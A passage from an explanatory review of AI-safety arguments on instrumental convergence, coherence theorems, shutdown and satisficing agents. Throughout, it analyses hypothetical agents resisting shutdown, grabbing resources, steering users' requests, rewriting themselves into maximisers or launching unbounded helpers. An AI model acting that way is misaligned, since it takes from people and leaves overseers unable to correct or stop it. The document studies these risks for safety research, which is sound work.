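The remaining bias is towards Sia keeping her present desires. Suppose she can either change her desires, after which she would certainly pick prize a, or keep them and choose freely between a and b. Changing leads to one possible world and keeping to a choice of two, so she keeps her desires in two cases out of three. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if they are right, an agent that ranks its actions by its current utility function will usually avoid a change that would make it work against that function.

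Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, self-improvement, technology or resources. In one of his examples, an agent called Sia can take a safe option, which keeps her alive and ends the game, or play Russian roulette, with a one in six chance of dying. If she survives, she faces the same choice again. More of her possible plans begin with roulette, so she is more likely to play if her desires are random. The example shows that keeping options open can conflict with staying alive. But the conflict depends on the safe option leaving her nothing more to decide, and staying alive usually keeps more options open.

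The result about pairs of plans is also compatible with Sia being likely to acquire resources. Suppose that ten plans begin with buying tools and one doesn't, and that each of the eleven is equally likely to be Sia's favourite. Between the plan without tools and any particular plan with them, she is equally likely to prefer either, but the chance that she buys tools is ten in eleven. Gallow's bias towards further choices already allows for this, but he doubts that resources and technology generally lead to more choices.

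Resources can be useful even if they don't give an agent more options. If several agents each want to push a heavy crate as far as possible in a different direction, a stronger motor helps all of them, though it gives none of them more moves to choose from. Gallow's model can't capture this advantage because it treats the values of similar outcomes as independent, so how much Sia likes a one-metre push is unrelated to how much she likes a two-metre push. The same assumption exaggerated the importance of having many states in the Dreamland problem, but here it hides a reason to acquire resources.

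### Why power can't rank every position

Even if agents with random goals tend to want power, it may be unclear which of two positions is the more powerful. Suppose that there are ten possible outcomes. Position A lets the agent rule out any one of them and leaves the other nine equally likely. Position B lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 1/4, with a 1/12 chance of each of the others. The table gives the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can get from each position:

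| Agent | Position A | Position B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes worth 1, one worth 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome worth 1, nine worth 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easily pleased agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the other agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Tarsney uses a case like this to prove that no single ranking of all positions can correctly predict which of two positions an agent is more likely to choose for every distribution of random goals. To predict the choice in such a case, people need to know something about how the agents got their goals.

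Absolute power is the exception, because an agent that could bring about any outcome with certainty would do at least as well as it could from any other position, whatever its goals. Near-absolute power would be almost as good.

Whether an agent should try to gain absolute power depends on its chance of success and on what it can expect if it doesn't try. Suppose success would give the agent its best outcome, with a utility of 1, and failure would give it a utility of 0. If it can expect 0.95 without trying, it will try only if its chance of success is above 95 per cent, but if it can expect just 0.1, any chance above 10 per cent is enough. A maximiser with modest desires in a comfortable position may therefore have no reason to try.

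Tarsney therefore thinks that instrumental convergence predicts more about AI agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power. It may predict little about agents in a world like the present one, where even the most powerful people fall far short of such power and trying to gain it is very risky. He also notes that an agent might dislike power-seeking in itself. It would then not be guaranteed to choose power, though random agents might still be more likely than not to do so.

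### From keeping options open to disempowering people

Keeping some wire in reserve is very different from seizing the world's metal. Thorstad argues that the case for an AI catastrophe needs a third claim, which he calls catastrophic goal pursuit, that a wide range of agents would probably seek certain means so far that succeeding would permanently and catastrophically disempower humanity. He argues that neither the theorems nor the usual informal argument establishes this claim.

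Turner and colleagues' main results concern options and shutdown, and they only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad objects that resistance to shutdown explains why people might fail to stop an agent that was already trying to disempower them, but not why it would try. POWER is compatible with benign aims, since an agent that wants to save whales also benefits from being better able to save them.

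This account of what the theorems leave unproved is fair, but it may understate the importance of shutdown. Designers who find they have given an agent the wrong goal need to be able to switch it off or change the goal. If most goals give an agent reason to prevent this, an otherwise minor mistake can become hard to correct. That makes a catastrophe more likely, though it doesn't show that most agents would seek one.

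More power for an agent doesn't always mean less for people. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, who would all accept any toppings anyone suggested. Each has absolute power over the pizza, and nobody loses by it. If they want different toppings and won't give way, one person's power limits another's. Gallow adds that people could give Sia more decisions to make, so a future without them might contain fewer choices for her. This weakens the argument that an agent would eliminate humanity to keep its options open, but it is less reassuring about resources that only one side can use, such as the last of the wire.

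The informal argument starts from misalignment instead. According to this argument, developers will probably deploy agents whose goals differ from what people want, and those agents will seek power over people. Thorstad replies that an agent that values green tea slightly too much is misaligned but harmless. The argument works only if the agents care far too little about whether they disempower people, or want something else so badly that it outweighs this concern.

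He doubts that training will go so wrong. The known examples of agents learning the wrong goal mostly come from simple systems, such as one that learned to open chests with keys but collected keys and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful. He also told GPT-4o, a language model from 2024, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked whether it would consider giving everybody tumours to speed up its research. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that the model could recognise why people would object, but it is only weak evidence of how a more capable system would act on its own over months. The key-collecting agent is equally weak evidence that such a system would try to take over the world.

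Thorstad's arguments leave open how likely catastrophic goal pursuit is. Tarsney remarks that even a 50 per cent chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power should worry people. Defenders can also drop the claim that most goals lead to catastrophe and argue from a narrower set of goals. Thorstad cares about things other than money, which is why he doesn't rob banks. An agent that maximises paperclips and cares about nothing else has no such reason to leave other people's metal alone. If it also has a good chance of getting away with taking the metal, it has a reason to do so, because the metal is useful and its goal omits everything that would count against taking it. The disagreement is then about how often training produces goals that omit so much, which Gallow also regards as an empirical question.

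## Must a capable agent be a utility maximiser?

Most worries about fixed goals and power-seeking concern agents that maximise something. If maximising is the problem, designers could try to build agents that don't maximise. According to what is usually called the coherence argument, this wouldn't work for long, because any sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximises expected utility. Omohundro gave an early version of the argument in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, another AI safety researcher, developed it further.

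### Four axioms and a threat

The argument relies on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern about preferences between lotteries. An agent's choices fit the maximisation of some expected utility if and only if its preferences satisfy four axioms:

- Completeness: for any two lotteries, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
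- Independence: if the agent prefers A to B, it also prefers a 30 per cent chance of A to a 30 per cent chance of B when the other 70 per cent leads to the same thing. The same goes for any other odds.
- Continuity: if the agent prefers A to B and B to C, then some gamble between A and C is better than B, and some other gamble between them is worse than B.

The agent doesn't have to calculate any utilities. It only has to choose as though it did.

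The theorem gives no reason to expect that an agent will satisfy the axioms. Defenders try to supply one by arguing that agents that violate the axioms can be exploited. Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, divides this argument into three premises: a series of trades can lead any agent that violates an axiom to a guaranteed loss; highly capable AI systems won't be open to such losses; and knowing that a system maximises expected utility helps people predict what it will do. He rejects all three, though he thinks weaker versions are defensible.

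### A money pump

Suppose the factory agent prefers a box of clips to a box of screws, screws to nails, and nails to clips, and would pay more than a dollar for each improvement. It starts with clips and $100. It pays a dollar to swap the clips for nails, another to swap the nails for screws, and a third to swap the screws for clips. It now has clips again and $97. After 33 rounds of these swaps, it has clips and $1.

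An agent that knows it will get only these three offers can escape. It sees that the third trade would bring it back to clips, so it stops at the nails, which it prefers. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, therefore sets a higher standard. The agent must pay for something that it could have kept for free, even though it knew in advance what choices it would face. The following offers meet this standard. The agent again owns a box of clips, and a trader announces three stages:

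1. The agent can pay $1 to keep its clips and end the dealings, or go on.
2. It can swap the clips for screws and stop, or go on.
3. It can swap the clips for nails, or keep them.

The agent reasons backwards from the last stage, where it would take the nails. At the second stage it is therefore choosing, in effect, between screws and nails, and it would take the screws. So at the start it is choosing between getting screws and paying a dollar to keep the clips. It pays the dollar, although it could have kept the clips for free by refusing every offer.

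### Options that an agent can't rank

This is a good argument against cyclic preferences, but an agent can violate the axioms without having them. In *There Are No Coherence Theorems*, Thornley (2023) focuses on completeness. An agent may have no preference between two things because it is indifferent or because it has what he calls a preferential gap. Making one of them slightly better shows which it is. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot once it contains eleven. But someone who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album may still have none when the egg comes with a dollar. If the egg and the album had equal utility, the extra dollar would make that person prefer the egg.

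Gaps can also be exploited by a money pump. The owner of the egg might swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. Neither trade goes against her preferences, yet she ends up with something worse than she had. Her preferences don't require her to accept both trades, however. Thornley proposes a rule that prevents the loss by forbidding her to choose an option worse than one she turned down earlier. Under this rule, she refuses the egg minus a dollar because she has already given up the egg, and she keeps the album.

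He also shows that following the rule never requires an agent to act against its preferences, provided that its strict preferences are transitive, it knows what trades are coming and it can reason backwards. Suppose it turns down A to reach a choice between B and C. It would do so only if at least one of them was not worse than A. The rule could force it to take C over a preferred B only if B was worse than A. But then C would also be worse than A, because it is worse than B, so the agent would not have turned down A.

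The rule would also save the agent with cyclic preferences, but it would make the agent act against one of them. At the last stage of the trader's game, the agent has already turned down screws, which it prefers to nails, so the rule forbids it to take nails. It must keep the clips even though it prefers nails to clips.

Thornley argues that none of the theorems people cite shows that agents must either maximise expected utility or risk choosing something worse than they could have had. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem does not concern such losses. The complete class theorem, a result from statistics, does, but it assumes completeness and transitivity. Gustafsson's arguments for the three expected utility axioms other than completeness also assume completeness.

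Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that every theorem has conditions and that people needn't list them all in an informal summary. He also proved a simple result, that an agent nobody can money-pump has no cyclic preferences. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that avoiding cycles is much less demanding than satisfying all four axioms. By the end, they largely agreed about the mathematics. Shah thinks the case for AI risk needs a separate argument that AI systems will pursue goals at all.

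Some philosophers had already given up completeness as a requirement of rationality. In *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency*, Bradley (2015) argued that a weaker condition, which allows gaps in an agent's preferences, is enough. Building on such work, Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, derived conditions under which an agent with gaps never accepts a sure loss or passes up a sure gain. His agent compares whole plans instead of judging each trade separately.

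### Would an agent fill its own gaps?

John Wentworth, another AI safety researcher, once thought that incomplete preferences could be harmless. In *Why Not Subagents?*, he and a co-author argue that agents have reason to get rid of such preferences. They imagine two friends who share a pizza and swap it for another only if both agree. The first friend prefers pepperoni to mushroom and mushroom to anchovy, and so vetoes any swap from mushroom to anchovy. The second prefers anchovy to pepperoni and pepperoni to mushroom, and so vetoes any swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If they have mushroom and can't swap it directly for pepperoni, they are stuck with it, although both would rather have pepperoni.

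The friends can do better by signing a contract that sometimes lifts each veto. Suppose they would otherwise get mushroom 30 per cent of the time, anchovy 30 per cent and pepperoni 40 per cent. A contract that keeps anchovy at 30 per cent, cuts mushroom to 20 and raises pepperoni to 50 makes both friends better off. By analogy, a single agent with such gaps in its preferences would gain by committing itself to a fuller ranking, and would have reason to keep doing so until it had a utility function. Wentworth and his co-author present this as an intuitive case, not a rigorous proof, and note that the friends might not agree on a contract if they expected different offers.

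The example depends on the veto rule. An agent that looks ahead and sees that it can get pepperoni will rule out any plan that ends with mushroom. It doesn't have to rank anchovy against pepperoni or mushroom to do this, so there is no loss for the contract to prevent.

A comment on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* raises the different objection that an agent that picks a plan at the start still fills the gaps in its preferences, only earlier. This is partly right. Once the owner of the egg has swapped it for the album, she acts as though she prefers the album to the egg minus a dollar. After enough choices, she could be hard to tell from a maximiser. This matters to designers who want to use gaps for safety, because they need the gaps to last.

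Defenders can also argue, more modestly, that for any capable agent with gaps, a designer could often build an equally capable and simpler one without them. People who train the most powerful agent they can, without understanding it well, may therefore get something close to a maximiser. This is plausible, but the axioms can't establish it because it is a prediction about training. The argument also doesn't show that an agent built with gaps would later lose them.

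### How much would exploitation cost?

Bales's argument differs from Thornley's. He suspects that the money pump for completeness works when the aim is to model behaviour, but he argues that no such pump exists for continuity. The nearest thing to one involves an agent that will pay a penny to avoid a 10 per cent chance of some disaster, another penny to avoid a 1 per cent chance, another for a 0.1 per cent chance, and so on without end. Each penny removes some risk, so the agent's loss isn't guaranteed, though paying may look foolish.

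He also doubts that capable systems would avoid every possible money pump. A pump only harms an agent if a trader operates it, and the trader has to know the agent's preferences and control the right goods. A trader who could do that might find it easier to lie to the agent or use better knowledge of the market, and the axioms don't protect against either. Company boards survive fierce competition even though majority voting can give them cyclic preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Y, Z, X and Carol ranks them Z, X, Y, the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, each by two votes to one.

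Making a system fully coherent also takes effort that designers could use elsewhere, for example to make it better at finance. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that for many utility functions, no efficient method produces choices that satisfy the axioms. An AI system with cyclic preferences might even judge a coherent successor not worth building. If the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor that ranks A above C will use resources to get A instead of C, even though the original system prefers C.

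Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation will push AI systems towards approximate maximisation, most strongly in situations they often face or in which someone is likely to exploit them. This is weaker than the original claim, but it offers limited reassurance, because a factory agent that occasionally wastes a dollar on screws could still turn all the metal in the district into clips.

### Any behaviour maximises something

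Even if the coherence argument succeeded completely, we could predict very little from it about what an agent will do, because any behaviour maximises some utility function. One such function assigns a utility of one to the agent's exact course of action and zero to everything else, so even a robot that only twitches counts as a utility maximiser.

The same reinterpretation can make the behaviour of a money-pumped agent consistent. Bales describes an agent that pays a penny to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to get an apple back. Its preferences seem cyclic, but it may want a banana at one o'clock, a carrot at two and an apple at three, in which case it got what it wanted for three pennies.

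The trades are a mistake only if we assume that the time of day makes no difference to the agent. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* (johnswentworth, 2024) makes a similar assumption by considering only values that depend on the state of the world at a final moment. Under that assumption, an agent that values money and ends the day with the same apple but three pennies fewer has wasted those pennies. The assumption also rules out the twitching robot's utility function, unless the twitches affect the final state.

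Limits like these turn "it maximises utility" into a prediction, and stricter limits make the prediction stronger. The theorems about power-seeking, for instance, rely on attaching rewards to states. But someone then has to show that the limits fit the AI systems people will build. Bales suggests studying current training methods, or arguing that successful agents tend to have simple goals. His example is an agent that gains one unit of utility for every chess game won, with no limit on where, when or how many. If AI systems had goals like that, they would plausibly seek resources and try to survive. This prediction rests mostly on the content of the goal, and the agent's coherence adds only that it will pursue the goal consistently.

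### Valuing conduct, or only part of the world

A utility function over whole histories can depend on how an agent behaves. Imagine a trading program that maximises only profit, and a second program that gets a utility of one for making the same trade as the first when that trade is legal, and for making no trade when it isn't. The second program maximises expected utility and performs as well as the first on legal trades, but it gains no utility from breaking the law to earn more.

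An agent can also have a narrow scope. Chess programs are far better than any human player, yet they choose only among legal moves. They don't distract their opponents or take over the computer that keeps score. A coding agent could similarly aim only at writing good code. Customers have practical reasons to want such agents, since an agent with fewer powers is less likely to wipe out their data or spend their money if it malfunctions.

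Such agents are hard to train. Developers can check a trading program's profits every evening, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One method is to train a profit-seeking program and then train a second to copy only its acceptable actions, which would very roughly double the cost. But if the first program is capable enough to be dangerous, it may do harm before the second is trained.

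These arguments become weaker as AI systems approach superintelligence, meaning abilities far beyond any person's. People might then find it much harder to get safe behaviour from an unsafe system, and might struggle to check whether an agent was obeying a rule such as "don't deceive us". Even careful owners might give agents more authority and ask for actions with wider effects. Narrow agents may therefore be most useful earlier, when people could also ask them for advice on what to build next.

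### Agents that are coherent only locally

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also want AI systems to be more like tools, with consistent preferences within a task and no goals beyond it. They think most AI systems already work this way. A route planner searches until it finds a route or runs out of time, and it can't try to run for longer because it has no representation of itself or its surroundings. General-purpose assistants are harder to confine to the goals of a single task, because they move between tasks and may understand that they are doing so.

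A natural idea is to give an assistant a reward that depends on the user's current request. If s is the state and c the request, the reward is R(s, c), and the total over T steps is

U = R(s₁, c₁) + R(s₂, c₂) + … + R(s_T, c_T)

The assistant then has a reason to influence the requests. If a poem usually earns it nine points and a repaired program earns five, it can score higher by persuading the user to ask for poems. Its goals vary with the request, but a single utility function still ranks everything that could happen across all requests.

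Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose removing that overall ranking. For any given schedule of requests, the assistant ranks all the ways of carrying them out. It has a preferential gap between any two histories with different schedules. The assistant therefore tries to write a good poem or repair the program well when asked, but has no preference about which request it gets. The proposal adapts Thornley's idea for an agent that neither seeks nor resists being switched off.

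They admit that nobody yet knows how to engineer such gaps at scale. They also say that gaps may be unnecessary if all powerful systems stay narrow, and that other methods might make a globally coherent agent safe. Another limitation is that the gaps remove the assistant's reason to manipulate the user but don't give it a reason not to. Since the assistant can't rank histories with different schedules, it wouldn't consider manipulating the user worse than leaving them alone, even if it lost several points by doing so. Designers would need a further rule to prevent this.

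### Does safety require breaking the axioms?

In *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) go further and argue that an agent that satisfies all the axioms is the wrong thing to aim for. They start with the assistance game, in which a robot tries to maximise a person's utility but has to learn that utility from her preferences. The robot can act, do nothing, or propose an action and let her either approve it or switch the robot off.

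Suppose the robot thinks its plan has a 60 per cent chance of being worth 10 to the person supervising it and a 40 per cent chance of being worth −10. Acting at once is worth 2 on average. If she always judges correctly, letting her decide is worth 6, because she stops the bad plan. If she makes the wrong decision a tenth of the time, letting her decide is still worth 5. But if the robot is certain that the plan is worth 10, her mistakes can only do harm, and letting her decide is worth 9, which is less than the 10 from acting at once. Benavoli and colleagues proved that when the person is only boundedly rational, the robot will stay under her supervision only if it explicitly models its uncertainty about her utility. Letting her decide is consistent with expected utility theory, since the robot still picks the action with the highest average value.

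Their other two requirements do. The people whose judgements train reward models usually can't say that they are unable to compare two answers. Someone forced to choose may choose differently the next time, and she then looks irrational to a robot that assumes her preferences are complete. That gives the robot less reason to defer to her, so Benavoli and colleagues argue that it should allow for gaps in her preferences.

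The remaining requirement concerns shutdown. If the factory agent loses 1,000 points for evading a shutdown instruction and earns one point per clip, it will evade the instruction to make 1,001 more clips. A larger penalty only raises the number of clips needed. Benavoli and colleagues instead give the instruction lexical priority, as in a dictionary, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The agent first compares plans by whether they obey the instruction, and counts clips only to break ties. This violates the continuity axiom, because no number of clips can outweigh disobedience.

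Bales's discussion of continuity shows a drawback of absolute priorities. If one plan has a one in a billion chance of violating a shutdown instruction and another has none, the agent will choose the second, however many clips it must give up. In practice nearly every plan carries some such risk, so the agent might spend all its effort reducing that risk and never make a clip, or it might need a threshold below which it ignores the risk. Benavoli and colleagues also acknowledge that the right preference is hard to learn from data, because whether a person wants the robot to shut down depends on what she has just told it.

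## Is an agent that settles for "good enough" safer?

If a capable agent doesn't have to be a maximiser, a satisficer is the obvious milder alternative. In the paperclip factory, several different agents could be described as "content with nine clips", and they behave differently, even though wanting so few clips seems to give an agent no reason to take anybody else's metal.

### Three agents that want nine clips

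The threshold agent accepts any plan whose expected number of clips is at least nine. The capped agent maximises expected utility, where utility equals the number of clips up to a maximum of nine. The searching agent looks at plans one at a time and takes the first that is good enough, much as Simon's house seller did.

Suppose one plan yields nine clips for certain. Another has a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of yielding 10¹⁰¹ clips and otherwise yields none, which averages to ten. The clip maximiser takes the gamble. The threshold agent may choose either plan, because both average at least nine. The capped agent values the gamble at only 9/10¹⁰⁰, so it makes the nine clips. The searching agent, if it judges plans by their averages, takes whichever it considers first. The gamble comes from a reader's comment on Stuart Armstrong's *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011). The reader thought the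 capped agent was the more intuitive kind of satisficer.

A capped agent can turn down very good gambles. If someone offers it a 99.9 per cent chance of a million clips, it values the offer at 8.991 and keeps its certain nine. Beckstead and Thomas call this sort of attitude timidity in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*. The alternative is recklessness, or giving up a sure thing for a tiny chance of something vast, and they show that recklessness conflicts with some very plausible principles. Timidity seems acceptable when the agent makes paperclips, but less so if it is trying to save lives.

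### Would a satisficer turn itself into a maximiser?

Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, had the threshold agent in mind. With a threshold of nine, it is content once it is 90 per cent sure that it has made ten clips, and it doesn't go on to make more or to count them obsessively. He worried about what such an agent would do if it could rewrite its own program. For any utility function U,

E[U | an agent maximises U] ≥ E[U | an agent satisfices U]

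because wherever the two agents would choose differently, the maximiser's choice has the higher expected utility. (Armstrong makes an exception for cases in which others penalise an agent specifically for being a maximiser.) Suppose the satisficer has a complicated plan for reaching nine clips. It could instead turn itself into a maximiser and let the maximiser work out what to do. If rewriting itself is simple, this is the easier route. Armstrong concluded that satisficers are probably as dangerous as maximisers, unless their designers manage to rule out every version of this trick.

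The inequality shows that a satisficer would find becoming a maximiser acceptable, but not that it would prefer to become one. A satisficer that already expects nine clips has no need to change. When a reader raised this point, Armstrong replied that becoming a maximiser would meet the agent's requirement, while remaining a satisficer might not.

Another reader, BruceyB, described a case in which an agent that remains a satisficer can expect less than its threshold. Sally, whose threshold is nine paperclips, goes on a game show that starts with a coin toss. If she loses, she gets eight paperclips. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and if she turns those down she gets ten. Sally knows she would accept the nine, because they meet her threshold. Her expected total is ½ × 8 + ½ × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. A maximiser would hold out for ten and expect ½ × 8 + ½ × 10 = 9, which is enough.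 So before the coin toss, Sally has a reason to rewrite herself as a maximiser.

The arithmetic is right, but the case depends on where the threshold lies. If it is 8.5 or less, Sally can stay as she is, and if it is above nine, even a maximiser can't reach it. She has a reason to change only if the threshold falls between those values, when she needs nearly everything the situation can yield. Even then, she could make a smaller change and program herself to refuse the first prize.

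She might not need to change at all. An agent that follows updateless decision theory chooses a complete plan in advance and sticks to it, so it would adopt the plan of refusing nine clips. Armstrong concluded that such a satisficer would often behave like a maximiser anyway. A reader pointed out that the two still differ whenever several plans reach the threshold, because the satisficer can then choose among them in its usual way.

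Armstrong argued that it backfires to require that the agent's expected utility never fall below the threshold after first reaching it. An agent that is 90 per cent sure of having ten clips might look in the box and find it empty, so its safest course is never to look. It would blind itself or switch itself off as soon as it reached the threshold.

Much of the remaining disagreement was about words. One reader objected that Armstrong's agent has the same utility function as a maximiser, with contentment added as a separate rule. The reader compared it to a man who wants as much money as possible and obeys the law, but can exempt himself from the law whenever he likes. If contentment is part of the utility function, as it is for the capped agent, the agent gains nothing by rewriting itself. Armstrong answered that such an agent is already a maximiser, and the two agreed that satisficers either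 are maximisers or tend to become them.

That conclusion is too strong for the threshold agent, as Sally's case shows, but the reader's distinction is useful. Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* contrasts Suzy, who takes what is good enough because it gives her what she really wants, with Mary, who wants as much good as possible but sometimes settles for less because of something else she cares about. The capped agent resembles Suzy. An agent resembles Mary if it would like a tenth clip but won't take a neighbour's wire to make it. Its restraint comes from its other concern, not from a threshold.

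### Helpers and endless counting

A satisficer can also cause trouble without changing itself. Another reader of Armstrong's post suggested that the simplest way to reach a threshold may be to build a helper that gathers resources without limit. The satisficer may need only nine clips, but the helper carries on unless someone has arranged for it to stop. A machine that copies itself while making clips would be dangerous even if it wasn't a maximiser. Armstrong thought it would be very tricky to program an agent not to unleash anything like this.

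However, a reader noted that trying to take over the world provokes opposition and might fail, so an agent with modest needs may do better by making modest requests. This makes a low threshold safer than a high one, at least while people are strong enough to resist.

The capped agent has a different problem, because it can never be completely certain that it has nine clips. *Superintelligence 12*, a reading-group guide to Nick Bostrom's book, summarises his version of the problem, in which an agent's only goal is to make ten paperclips. Once it seems to have made them, it still gains more by checking than by doing nothing. The article *soft optimizer* describes an agent that gets a utility of one if at least one car is pink and zero otherwise, so it ranks a 0.9999 chance of success above a 0.999 chance. If using more energy always adds a little more certainty, this agent will use all the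 energy it can get.

Suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that the factory has no clips. Suppose also that the agent could replace any missing clips, and that each further check halves the remaining risk. The first check is then worth 0.045 of a clip to the capped agent, and each later check is worth half as much as the one before. The value never reaches zero, so the agent never stops if checking has no downside. If each check is as bad for the agent as losing a thousandth of a clip, it stops after six.

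A small penalty on resource use therefore helps a great deal, provided that it covers all the resources used for checking. An agent penalised only for using its own electricity might still turn its neighbour's workshop into counting equipment. Time limits also help. If the agent needs nine clips at noon, nothing it does afterwards can affect whether it succeeds, although it may still take whatever seems useful before then. *Superintelligence 12* similarly argues that short time horizons and goals that require few resources make long-term investment in infrastructure less worthwhile.

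If a 95 per cent chance of a pink car is enough, the threshold agent can paint one car and stop instead of checking for ever. But *soft optimizer* points out that this rule also permits extreme plans, such as using up a planet to raise the chance to 99.999999 per cent.

### What a threshold leaves open

By 2015, Armstrong thought the deeper fault was that the usual definition of a satisficer allows all sorts of pathological behaviour, as he argued in *Defining a limited satisficer*. A threshold doesn't guarantee that an agent will make the least effort needed, disturb as little as it can, or give up if it can't succeed without causing a mess, though people imagine that it will. The factory agent can make nine clips by bending nine coils, but it can also flood the district or build a clip maximiser in addition to making the nine clips. All three plans score at least nine, so the definition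 doesn't favour the first. Designers who want minimum effort or minimum disturbance have to define it and build it in.

One reader suggested having the agent consider options that take little effort and do little harm first. An agent that has to keep a room at the right brightness would start with adjusting the curtains. It would consider launching a satellite to block the sun much later, and destroying the sun so late that it would almost certainly never get there. In effect, the agent looks for the plan x with the least effort and harm n(x) among those whose utility u(x) reaches the threshold.

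The order in which the agent considers plans has to reflect harm as well as effort, because a plan that takes little effort can still do great harm. As another reader remarked, making ten paperclips and killing everyone may take only slightly more effort than making ten paperclips. If the search considers the lethal plan first, the agent accepts it.

A threshold also restrains an agent only while the threshold is easy to reach. If a rival keeps destroying its paperclips, an agent that needs nine may use everything it has to stop the rival. To avoid this, Armstrong proposed making the threshold depend on how hard the goal turns out to be, as sensible people do when they decide what to settle for.

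Adding thresholds for other things might narrow the range of acceptable plans. A reader of the 2011 post argued that an agent with hundreds of thresholds, for most of the things people care about, would find it hard to satisfy them all while ruining everything else. Armstrong replied that many thresholds can be combined into one. If U₁ and U₂ have thresholds N₁ and N₂, the agent can require the smaller of the two surpluses to be positive on average:

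E[min(U₁ − N₁, U₂ − N₂)] > 0

The combined rule is stricter than the separate ones. A coin flip that gives either 20 clips and no nails or 20 nails and no clips averages ten of each, so it passes two separate thresholds of nine. But the smaller of the two surpluses is −9 whichever way the coin lands, so the flip fails the combined test. The reader's suggestion is sound, but the safety comes from what is on the list, so a maximiser would also be safer if its utility function covered hundreds of the things people care about.

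### Satisficers designed to stay satisficers

In *Creating a satisficer*, Armstrong (2015) also tried to design satisficers that would avoid these problems. He wanted an agent that would be a poor ally to anything maximising its goal and a weak enemy to anything minimising it. His scheme uses two other agents, a designer and an inspector. The designer wants one quantity, u, to be large and another, v, to be small, but has to design the satisficer before learning what u and v are. The inspector wants v to be large, cares very slightly about u, and can veto the design.

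Suppose u turns out to be the number of clips, up to an easily reached cap, and v the number of trees. The satisficer should bring clips close to the cap, because both agents like clips. It shouldn't add many trees, or the designer would not have built it, and it shouldn't destroy many, or the inspector would have vetoed it. Since v could have been almost anything, the satisficer has to leave nearly everything alone.

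A commenter objected that the scheme protects only what the possible values of v describe. If none of them comes close to human values, the satisficer could destroy what people care about without changing any of them on average. Armstrong replied that killing or disabling everyone would make the world much easier for other agents to take over, which would have a large effect on v. The commenter then suggested that the satisficer could get round this by handing the world to an agent chosen at random, which might plant trees everywhere or cut them all down, with the odds set so that the expected number of trees stays the same. The objection is serious because an average can stay the same even if every possible outcome is a disaster.

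A later design, the doubly bounded satisficer from *Not all non-maximisers become maximisers* (2017), tries to keep the expected value of U between a lower limit q and an upper limit r. It generally won't become a U-maximiser, since that could push the expected value above r, or a U-minimiser, since that could push it below q.

The results can be odd. Suppose that the agent will see two numbers, each drawn at random between 0 and 1, and then choose one of them as its utility. Choosing at random gives ½ on average, and always choosing the higher number gives ⅔. If the agent's limits lie very close to ½, it can choose at random. If they lie very close to ⅔, it has to behave almost exactly like a maximiser. For limits in between, it can use a mixture, such as taking the higher number when both are above ½ and choosing at random otherwise. This averages ¼ × 5/6 + ½ × ½ + ¼ × ¼ = 25/48. (Armstrong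 gives 19/48, but the higher of two random numbers between ½ and 1 averages 5/6, not the 1/3 in his sum.)

If such an agent can't modify itself, it may prefer not to learn something that would change its expected value. Armstrong described the design as not directly useful and offered it only as an example of an agent that doesn't immediately want to become a maximiser. Limiting the expected value also doesn't prevent extreme outcomes. An agent that must make nine paperclips on average could take a gamble with a 1 in 10¹⁰⁰ chance of producing 9 × 10¹⁰⁰ paperclips.

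### Retargetability

Even a satisficer that never changes itself or builds a helper might seek power, because Turner and Tadepalli's proof that retargetable agents tend to seek power doesn't assume that the agents maximise.

Let A and B be two sets of outcomes, and let θ be the input that sets the agent's target, such as its utility function. Write p(A | θ) for the probability that the agent chooses an outcome in A. The decision rule is retargetable from A to B by n permutations if, whenever p(A | θ) > p(B | θ), each permutation turns θ into a new input for which B is more likely than A. The new inputs must be permissible, and different permutations must never produce the same new input.

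It follows that at least n times as many permuted versions of any θ favour B as favour A. To see why, suppose that k versions favour A. Applying the first permutation to them gives k versions that favour B. Applying the second gives another k, all different from the first k. After all n permutations, there are at least nk versions that favour B.

For example, a dial with six settings might select A at 1 and B at the other five. Swapping 1 with any of the other five changes the choice from A to B, so n is 5, and five settings favour B for every one that favours A. A rule that always selects A isn't retargetable, because no input changes its choice.

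Turner and Tadepalli also proved that a rule is retargetable in this way if it depends only on the options' expected utilities and B contains n copies of A. The result covers agents that maximise utility, minimise it, or try a few options at random and keep the best. It also covers satisficers that choose at random among all options above a threshold.

### A satisficer with three outcomes

In the simplified Pac-Man game, which ends in death, a cherry or an apple, the outcomes are worth 10, 5 and 0 in some order. A satisficer with a threshold of 7 accepts only the outcome worth 10, so it behaves like a maximiser. With a threshold of 3, it chooses at random between the outcomes worth 10 and 5, and with a threshold of 0, among all three. The table gives its probability of survival.

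| Value of death | Threshold 7 | Threshold 3 | Threshold 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 5 | 1 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| Average | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

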